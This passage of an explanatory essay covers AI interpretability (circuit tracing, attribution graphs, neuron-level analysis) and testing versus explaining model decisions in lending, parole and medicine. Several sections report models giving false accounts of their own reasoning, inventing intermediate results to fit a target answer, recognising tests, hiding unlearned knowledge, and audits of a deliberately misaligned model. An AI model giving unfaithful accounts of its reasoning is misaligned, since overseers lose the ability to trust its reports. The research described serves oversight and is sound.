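| In program A, set "income OR job" to false | refuses | refuses |
| In program A, set "income OR job" to true | approves | refuses |
| In program B, set "debt AND income" to false | approves | refuses |
| In program B, set "debt AND income" to true | approves | approves |

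Setting the step in program B to true gets a loan for someone with high debt, which changing the step in program A can never do. In the fourth row, setting "debt AND income" to false has no effect on the first applicant, because the other half of program B still approves them. An engineer who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the program never uses that step.

A neural network has no labeled steps, only neurons that hold numbers. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a mechanistic explanation therefore needs two parts. One is an algorithm that people can understand, such as program A. The other is a map that links each step of the algorithm to particular neurons and specifies which of their values count as true and which as false. The part of the network that carries out the algorithm is called a circuit.

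Suppose an engineer suspects that a group of neurons stores the value of "income OR job". The engineer runs the network on an applicant with high debt, a high income and no stable job, and records the values of those neurons. The engineer then runs it on the refused applicant from the first section, who has low debt, a low income and no stable job, and pastes in the recorded values. Program A predicts an approval, because debt is low and the pasted value of "income OR job" is true. Program B predicts a refusal, because both of its steps were false for the first applicant. The network refuses both applicants when it runs normally, so an approval in this test couldn't have been copied from the first applicant's run.

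Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of cases and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the swaps should leave the output unchanged. The eight kinds of applicant make 64 pairs, and according to program A, the decision should change in only 12 of them. Even if the engineer had chosen neurons that do nothing, the predictions would be right 81% of the time. The swaps that should change the output are therefore a better test than the overall score.

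### Tracing a language model's steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this kind of experiment to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had no candidate algorithm to start from, and most of the model's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full:

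1. Find features. The researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons' work using 30 million replacement units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to Texas, for example.
2. Trace the connections. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the final answer up or down. They drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
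3. Change a feature. They go back to the original model and suppress one group of features, or add another.
4. Compare the effect with the prediction from the graph.

In their first example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained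 the memorized link, in the form of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

A list of active features alone would not have shown this. Barez and colleagues argue that features describe what a network represents at one moment, and that explaining its behavior also requires knowing how it combines them from layer to layer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) applies this point to a medical case from Lindsey and colleagues' study, in which either a superficial route or a deeper one could lead to the same answer. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, but features for it were active and fed into features for its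 other symptoms. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had already been active as a rival diagnosis.

The method can also reveal steps that are hard to guess from the output. Asked for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, but could not tell whether the model had planned nothing in the other half or their features didn't capture the plan.

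### How the model adds

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as people learn to do. One set estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

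The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the features for the prompt that had produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same parallel calculation as before. The reply describes a correct way to add and justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, who chose the stockings on the right and credited their quality, made a similar mistake.

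An experiment on the memorized table supports the tracing. The model uses the same features when it completes citations, because a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year. In one citation the answer was 1995. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's answer to 1998, which fits the table, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The result doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a 1. A sharper test would replace "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 4", which also ends in 5 but carries nothing. The schoolbook method would then turn 36 + 59 into 85, while the parallel calculation would still give 95.

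*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the same kinds of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from a different company, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It examined the model's own neurons instead of a trained imitation network, and found neurons that did these jobs, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model or of the imitation network.

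Lindsey and colleagues chose to write about their successes, including addition. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. These accounts can be wrong, as in the addition example, but they are sometimes right. After choosing visual disturbances, the model wrote that the patient's condition strongly suggested preeclampsia, and the experiment with the suppressed features confirmed that preeclampsia had determined the choice.

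In other cases the tracing supported the written reasons less well. Given a man with worsening fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model chose to ask about chest pain. It wrote that chest pain could indicate several acute heart conditions and would change how urgently the patient needed care. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses in this way. The features for an acute heart problem got only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. In another example, the model worked backward from a target answer, making up the result of an intermediate calculation so that its written steps would appear to produce that answer.

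Researchers can catch some false accounts without looking inside the model. Suppose they give a model 100 multiple-choice questions twice, and the second time add a note saying that a professor favors a particular wrong answer. The model switches to the professor's answer on 40 questions, and its written reasoning mentions the note on 12 of those. To allow for chance, the researchers also repeat the questions without the note, and the model switches to the same wrong answer on 4. That leaves about 24 answers that the note changed but the reasoning explained some other way. This kind of test measures only the influences that researchers think to add. It would not have uncovered the parallel calculation in the addition example, because there was no misleading note to remove.

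Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can find the answer before it writes anything doesn't need the written steps, so they can be wrong even when the answer is right.

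### When several circuits fit

Suppose a network contains both loan programs and approves an applicant if either one does. If a researcher deleted program B, the remaining network would still make all eight decisions correctly. Another researcher could delete program A instead and get the same result. Each would report a circuit with a perfect score that left out one of the network's two programs.

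Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can calculate XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds. Many different circuits in the network reproduced its answers without error. For any one circuit, the researchers also found several consistent interpretations of what its neurons were calculating.

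Interventions would show that program A doesn't fully explain the double loan network. If it did, setting "income OR job" to false in the network's copy of program A should lead to a refusal, but program B would go on approving. Interventions didn't settle which algorithm the XOR network uses. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network under every possible intervention on their steps. Each also matched in more than one place in the network. This is probably partly because the researcher chooses which neurons stand for a step and which of their values count as true, so there are many ways to find a match.

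Two different explanations can both be true. If a neuron holds 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of the two advantages an applicant has, one person can say that the neuron counts the advantages and another that it records whether there are any. The second explanation is correct but less detailed. Méloux and colleagues excluded such differences by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying, so the explanations they compared did conflict.

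They discuss several replies. A pragmatist could say that an explanation only has to predict the network's behavior or help people control it, so two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. Someone who wants to understand the network may find that unsatisfying, and could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of test to agree. It is hard to say how far the problem extends to large models, because nobody can list all the circuits in one.

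Whether the lender runs program A or program B matters to an engineer who has to change the policy, but not to the refused applicant, since a high income or a stable job would be enough in both. If the lender decides that a high income should no longer count, the engineer of the double network might remove income from program A, test nothing further, and leave program B approving the same people as before.

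A related problem arises when a network handles similar cases in different ways. Program B, for example, approves one applicant based on income and another based on the job. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model processes every example of the task the same way. In its experiments, circuits from different versions of the same task could have few connections in common, and a circuit from one version could do badly at reproducing the model's behavior on another. The paper instead sorts the examples by how the model appears to process them and finds a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests them by checking whether each circuit works better on its own group.

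### What a trace leaves out

An attribution graph describes the imitation network, and the original may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues add a correction wherever the two disagree on a given prompt, so that the imitation matches the original, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Their method also takes as given the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another. The graph can therefore show what the model did with the information that reached a word, but not why that information was moved there.

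The intervention experiments are the check on these claims, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the method guarantees some of the results. To change a feature, Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that features in those layers show the effect the graph predicts. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin", which the procedure does not guarantee.

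The amount of material to interpret is also an obstacle. A practiced researcher can often spot the main steps in a good graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, but each graph covers only one prompt and one word of output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 says that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. Many of these concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on why the model did what it did.

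That update tested averaging a model's activity over a whole turn of the conversation before looking for features. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out a turn from ten others, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features. Averaging makes a conversation easier to survey but loses some of the detail that an exact trace would need.

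### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers built imitation networks because they believed a model's own neurons were tangled. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the example that introduced the theory, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, and says no one has published a second convincing case.

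Cammarata thinks that a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things has usually started with one job and branched out to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without the middle step, the first and last look unrelated. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

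Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns against putting much weight on the 90%, which depends on what one counts as a single job and on whether weak activations matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of its ability depends on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron detects.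 In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and used the description to simulate it, which repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems to respond to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, but in both cases it contributes the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent related ideas.

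Within days, a group writing as inneratom-ai replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), which applied Tigges and colleagues' limit, a 2.9% rise in error, to 23 open models. Within each family, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word or piece of a word.

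The two sides are measuring different things. Cammarata's evidence suggests that people can understand far more of a model's parts than most researchers believed in 2023, while the reply concerns how many parts contribute to one answer. Someone could know the meaning of every neuron in the larger Gemma model and still be unable to follow the calculation because too many neurons are involved. Even so, readable neurons make circuits easier to find, because researchers no longer have to wonder whether a step exists only in an imitation of the model.

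### From complete accounts to useful ones

In 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the field's goal to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. Two leading teams have since turned to less ambitious work. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems where it could measure its progress. A year later Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, now gives more priority to work that could improve safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company needed to find out why its models had misbehaved in real incidents.

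One tool that the Anthropic team finds promising translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first receives the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text, and writes a description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state.

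When researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they obtained descriptions indicating that the model represented a situation as a test, although its output had not mentioned this. They confirmed such findings with other methods, which is necessary because training does not directly reward a description for being true or even readable. A false description could persist if it helped the second copy reconstruct the numbers. Even a true description of the model's state doesn't show how that state affected its behavior. Knowing that the model represented a situation as a test, for example, doesn't establish that it would have acted differently otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to change that part of the state and observe the effect, as they did with Texas.

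According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for publicly available models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main protection. A simpler tool from the same team, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a version that is better at finding the intermediate results a model uses, such as the state in the Dallas example.

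Partial knowledge of a model's internals can already reveal things that behavioral tests miss. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to unlearn knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. In the more routine task of detecting harmful text, using neurons generally worked better than a keyword search and usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

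### How complete an account has to be

An explanation of a loan decision doesn't need to include the value of every neuron, only as much detail as its purpose requires. A researcher who claims to have found the circuit for a behavior should say which inputs the claim covers, and the circuit should pass at least two tests on those inputs. The circuit alone should reproduce the behavior, and the network should lose the behavior when the circuit is removed. In the double loan network, program A passes the first test but fails the second, because the network makes the same decisions without it. The researcher can conclude from this failure that there is more to find. The account should also predict the results of interventions that weren't used to find it, for the same reason that a rule of thumb needs testing on new cases.

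By this standard, the explanation of "Austin" is good evidence for one step in one answer, but it doesn't fully explain that answer, because the shortcut from Dallas also contributed. The explanation of addition applies more widely, because the same features appeared in sums, citations and tables, and similar ones appeared in another model. Neither explanation comes close to covering a whole language model.

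Auditors have the hardest requirement to meet, because they want to know that something is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a lender's network contains a hidden rule against applicants from one neighborhood, and a search of the network finds nothing. The chance drops to 7.7% if the search would detect such a rule 25% of the time, and to about 0.6% if it would detect one 95% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a failure to find problems with their 2025 method would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

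Researchers can estimate how well a search method finds faults by planting one in a model and asking an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents that could read the translated activity did better than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without access to the data that had produced the fault. Faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones, so the success rate in these tests is probably an upper limit on the rate for accidental faults.

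## Testing and justifying decisions without explaining them

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to argue that people can reasonably trust something they don't understand. People trust the drug because of clinical trials and the agencies that review them. Understanding isn't enough for trust either. If a hospital ranked transplant patients by a simple formula that anyone could read, and the formula marked down people who drive red sports cars, patients who read it would trust it less.

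On this view, a lender that can't explain its model should instead show that the model works and that its decisions are defensible.

### The charge of insincerity

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) imagine a judge who denies a defendant parole. The defendant asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the defendant that the lack of one was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cares about diplomas. If everyone who got parole that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have had equally good evidence that the defendant was denied parole for not wearing one.

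Babic and Cohen say that LIME and SHAP work like the clerk, which makes their explanations "insincere-by-design". In another of their examples, a law school's neural network admits applicants based on a test score and a grade average. The boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, which the explanation replaces with a straight line. According to a line that fits well near the average applicant, someone with a very high test score needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. The school could draw a second line to explain that person's rejection, but this line would be wrong about other applicants. Two rejected applicants who compared explanations would find that the school had given them incompatible rules.

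Like the rationalization objection, the charge applies to surrogates but not to counterfactuals, because a lender can confirm a counterfactual by rerunning its model. In a review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Price extends the charge to chatbots. Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reply isn't guaranteed to be true, as Claude's false account of how it added numbers showed.

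### Two kinds of reason

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

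Post-hoc explanations, they argue, are supposed to give motivating reasons but don't. A justification only has to give normative reasons, which people can provide without looking inside the model. American appeals courts already work roughly this way. An appeals judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and doesn't normally try to discover what really motivated the decision.

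To justify someone's place in a queue for kidneys, for example, the people who run it would have to say what the queue should achieve, such as helping those who need a transplant most or those likely to live longest with one. They would also have to say what it must ignore, such as race. Then they would check the results. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, hold the first 50 places, and 50 healthier Black patients in their twenties hold the rest. People can see that this order is hard to defend without looking inside the algorithm. Someone could defend the procedure if a lottery had produced the order, though Babic and colleagues consider lotteries the wrong way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

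Babic and Cohen had considered and rejected a similar proposal in 2023. They gave the example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other, where the second has to know why the first slows down. Suppose the first slows because of thick cloud but says it was because of the distance between them. That would also be a good reason to slow down, but the second pilot won't expect him to slow at the next cloud, and they might crash. The refused loan applicant also needs the real reason. "You have borrowed too little" would be an acceptable reason for some refusals, but acting on it wouldn't help this applicant.

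Their other example was a racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse is an acceptable reason for a longer sentence, but the judge never applies that standard to White defendants.

The 2026 paper can answer the second example because it calls for a justification of the whole pattern of outcomes, and that pattern would expose the judge. It offers less of an answer about the pilots. It still favors readable models where available and accepts that a justification may not show people what to change.

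A justification can also depend on facts that someone has to test. The lender might defend the refusal by saying that people with low incomes and no stable job often default, but this defense fails if they don't.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black box problem at all. One argument is that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method makes an algorithm interpretable. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, lists several things a person might need to understand, including the prediction, the inner workings and the justification. Describing how an algorithm works may not justify its decision. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons were firing.

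The other argument is that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and may be able to achieve that without it. When they treat a lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook these other solutions.

The first argument is a good reason to say which question an explanation should answer, but doing so removes most of the vagueness. For example, "Would a stable job have changed the decision?" is a precise question. The second argument is stronger, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model misses more illness in women than in men can count the errors. Studying a diagram of the network would be slower and less certain. Krishnan doesn't claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

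### Models that may have no short explanation

Some models may be hard to explain because the patterns they have learned are complicated. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, and that this is less of a problem than it seems. People already accept a similar limit in physics, where no short answer could tell a layperson why the experimental data show that the Higgs boson exists, or how the data would have looked if it didn't. Most people rely on specialists and on technology that works. A credit model that uses thousands of facts about each applicant might be equally hard to summarize, but no community of specialists has spent years learning to understand it.

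In one thought experiment, a model detects cancer in microscope images by looking for two clusters of protein, which nearly always occur together in cancerous cells. Cluster A alone gives an AUC of 0.99, and cluster B alone gives 0.989. B is dark and ugly, as people expect cancer to be, while A looks like healthy tissue. A doctor sees an explanation showing that the model gives slightly more weight to A, and asks the developers to favor B instead. If they should refuse to give up even this little accuracy for an explanation that looks right, it is hard to see why they should put research time and computing power into explanations instead of accuracy.

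One reply is that the model is already explainable. The developers can show which clusters it uses and how well each one predicts cancer, and the doctor dislikes the answer. Another is that demanding explanations may improve accuracy by discouraging models from fitting chance patterns in the data. The story also assumes that A really is better, but with 1,000 cancerous and 1,000 healthy samples, chance typically shifts an AUC near 0.99 by about 0.002, twice the gap between the clusters, though comparing both on the same samples reduces the error.

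The doctor's suspicion may also be evidence. If A were a by-product of how one laboratory prepares its slides, it could predict cancer there and fail everywhere else. Testing A on slides from other laboratories would settle the matter. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma deserved the same suspicion.

### What testing involves

In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2022) asks whether people should explain black boxes or test them. Mayo quotes medical researchers who would rather have well-designed clinical trials than explanations. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the model, then compare their health outcomes.

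Random assignment matters because a success rate depends on who gets which treatment. Mayo considers a question that advocates of black boxes like to ask: would you choose a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations or a doctor who succeeds in 80%? Perhaps the hardest cases go to the doctor. These invented figures show how much difference that could make:

| | Success in easy cases | Success in hard cases | Share of cases that are hard | Overall success |
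|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 92% | 72% | 10% | 90% |
| Doctor | 96% | 76% | 80% | 80% |

The doctor is better at both kinds of operation. A randomized trial would show this because the machine and the doctor would get similar mixes of cases.

Mayo's standard is the severe test, one that would probably have shown a claim to be false if it were. An audit that included only men could not severely test the claim that a model treats women fairly. Readable models need severe tests too. Mayo recalls a model at Duke University that predicted which chemotherapy would suit breast cancer patients. It probably wasn't a black box, but doctors were using it before anyone had validated it, and its developers had left out data that didn't fit.

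**Error rates for subgroups.** A high overall score can hide a serious failure in one subgroup. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, 9,000 from one group and 1,000 from another, and a tenth of each group is seriously ill. The model gives no false alarms, but it misses 5% of the ill people in the larger group (45 people) and 40% of those in the smaller one (40 people). It is still right more than 99% of the time overall.

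Decisions alone may not reveal why outcomes differ between groups. Babic and colleagues describe a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The White patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure of illness may miss more illness in Black patients. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need a measure without that fault.

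Testers can also stress-test a model by creating difficult cases. They might delete part of an application, change only the applicant's address, or feed a medical model images from an unfamiliar scanner. For the loan model, they could generate the applicants a recession would produce and see how many it refuses. Such tests show how the model's decisions would change, but not whether the new decisions would be right.

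**Monitoring after release.** A trial's results apply to the model and patients at the time of the trial. If a hospital later updates the model or starts treating different patients, it has to keep measuring the model's errors. As with a rule of thumb, it should decide in advance what failure rate would make it stop using the model.

### Answers that can be checked without an explanation

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case in which nobody needs to know how a model found its answer. AI systems now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, including some that solve problems that had been open for decades. A small program, the checker, rejects a proof unless every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. If the proof passes, the theorem is true however the model found the proof.

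People still have to trust the checker, and they have to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem they had in mind. Both take much less work than understanding the network that wrote the proof.

Checking each proof also removes the need to estimate how often the model fails. A model that was wrong 99 times in 100 would still be useful for mathematics, because the checker would reject the 99 bad proofs. Lenders have no such program to reject bad loan decisions.

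### Why loans and parole are harder to test

A lender that makes a three-year loan in December 2026 won't know until December 2029 whether the borrower has repaid in full. If the lender updates its model every year, it will have done so at least twice by then. Early defaults provide some information sooner, but only about borrowers who default quickly.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. It was right about 570 approvals, but it could have been right about all 400 refusals or none, so its overall accuracy is between 57% and 97%. A lender can narrow the range by approving a random sample of those it would refuse, but a parole board that did the same would release prisoners its model rates as dangerous.

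Sometimes decisions can't be checked against anyone's actual outcome. When the pandemic stopped students in England from sitting a major exam, the authorities used an algorithm to set their grades. Mayo cites a report that the algorithm used each school's past results, which raised scores for students at private schools and in wealthy areas and lowered them for less advantaged students. Students with low grades couldn't point to an exam paper to show that the grades were wrong. Even if the grades had been accurate on average, students could reasonably object to being marked on the performance of earlier students at their school.

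Conditions also change. Mayo reports that the econometrician Aris Spanos criticizes algorithmic modeling for assuming, without testing, that all the data are independent draws from the same distribution. The recession described earlier would break that assumption for the loan model. By the time the lender had complete results from before the recession, its current applicants would differ from the people in those results.

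### What it costs to refuse an accurate system

Medical diagnoses fall between proofs and loan decisions in how easily they can be checked, because doctors can often check a diagnosis soon after someone suggests it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right in 36% of cases with textbooks and the internet, and in 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

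These figures probably overstate what a hospital would gain. Sizov (2026) points out in *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnoses in Difficult Cases* that the doctors worked alone, while specialists or teams normally handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients in Boston.

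If only a tenth of the 33-point gap on emergency cases held up in practice, a hospital that refused to use the system until someone could explain it would still miss about 33 correct diagnoses in every 1,000 such cases. Doctors can read the agents' debate, but it may not reflect how the underlying language models reached their answers. They can often check an unexpected diagnosis with a blood test or a biopsy instead. When treatment can't wait or the test is itself dangerous, the system's record in trials matters much more.

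### Situations that nobody tested

The main objection to relying on tests is that they cover only the situations someone thought to test. With thirty yes/no features, even a million tests would cover less than a tenth of one percent of the possible inputs. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical models as a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure the models generalize beyond the cases developers have seen.

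The reply is too strong, because a random sample includes combinations that nobody thought of. If a model fails for one patient in twenty, a trial of several hundred ordinary patients will almost certainly include some of its failures, even if no researcher could have predicted them. But a random sample can easily miss rare failures, and it can't include conditions that don't exist yet.

Explanations can help with those cases by suggesting what to test. In the photographs of wolves and huskies, snow always meant a wolf, so testing on more photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the error. Someone who saw the highlighted snow would know to test the model on a husky in snow. Similarly, doctors don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but understanding how an overdose damages the liver led to an antidote.

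Mayo similarly suggests that explanation methods could be used to probe a model and challenge its decisions rather than to imitate it. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be complete or even mostly right. If it wrongly indicates that a loan model depends on the applicant's address, the lender loses only the time it takes to check.

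## How much an explanation of one decision reveals about the model

A wrong explanation does little harm if it is only used to suggest tests, but many people also use explanations to draw conclusions about other cases. A refused applicant wants to know what the model will do if they apply again with a higher salary, and an auditor who reads fifty explanations hopes to learn how the model treats everyone else.

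For the loan model, we can check such conclusions by counting. The model can approve or refuse each of the eight kinds of applicant, so there are 256 possible models. The refusal shows that the model refuses people with low debt, a low income and no stable job, which leaves 128 models. The applicant's anchor, "low income and no stable job", has a precision of 1, so the model must also refuse people with high debt, a low income and no stable job. That leaves 64 models, because the model could still approve or refuse each of the other six kinds of applicant. Even a perfect anchor determines the decision only for the cases it covers, which here are a quarter of the kinds of applicant.

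The counterfactual "a stable job would have been enough" also reveals the model's decision for one more kind of applicant, which leaves 64 possible models. The SHAP values leave only the right one, though nobody would see this by looking at a bar chart of them. They add up to −3/8, so an applicant who knows that the baseline is the average over all eight kinds can work out that the model approves exactly three of them. Only one set of three gives debt a score as high as +5/24.

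### What counts as information

SHAP succeeds here because so few models are possible. Günther and colleagues ask what happens when there are many more. They start with the set of models that the recipient considers possible beforehand, such as all decision trees. The prediction set contains the models in it that give the applicant the same output as the real model. The explanation set contains the members of the prediction set that would also produce the same explanation. In the loan example, the prediction set has 128 members and the anchor's explanation set has 64.

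An explanation can rule out some models without revealing anything useful. The gradient, for example, measures how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly. A decision tree's output is constant between cutoffs, so its gradient is almost always zero. If an applicant earns £30,000, a gradient of zero rules out trees with a cutoff at exactly £30,000. But it doesn't rule out a tree with a cutoff a penny higher, which could make the same decisions as one of those trees about everyone else.

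Günther and colleagues therefore compare the prediction set and the explanation set on a random sample of other cases. An explanation is informative if, for some sample size, there is a chance that it rules out a pattern of decisions on the sample, meaning that a model in the prediction set could produce that pattern but no model in the explanation set could. Otherwise, it is uninformative. This is a low standard, since ruling out one pattern on a million cases would be enough to meet it.

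### Which explanations are informative

The table gives their main results, which apply to features that vary continuously, such as income, when every region of possible values has some chance of containing an applicant. The gradient results also require the values to lie in a bounded range. In the other results for unrestricted models, outputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
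|---|---|---|
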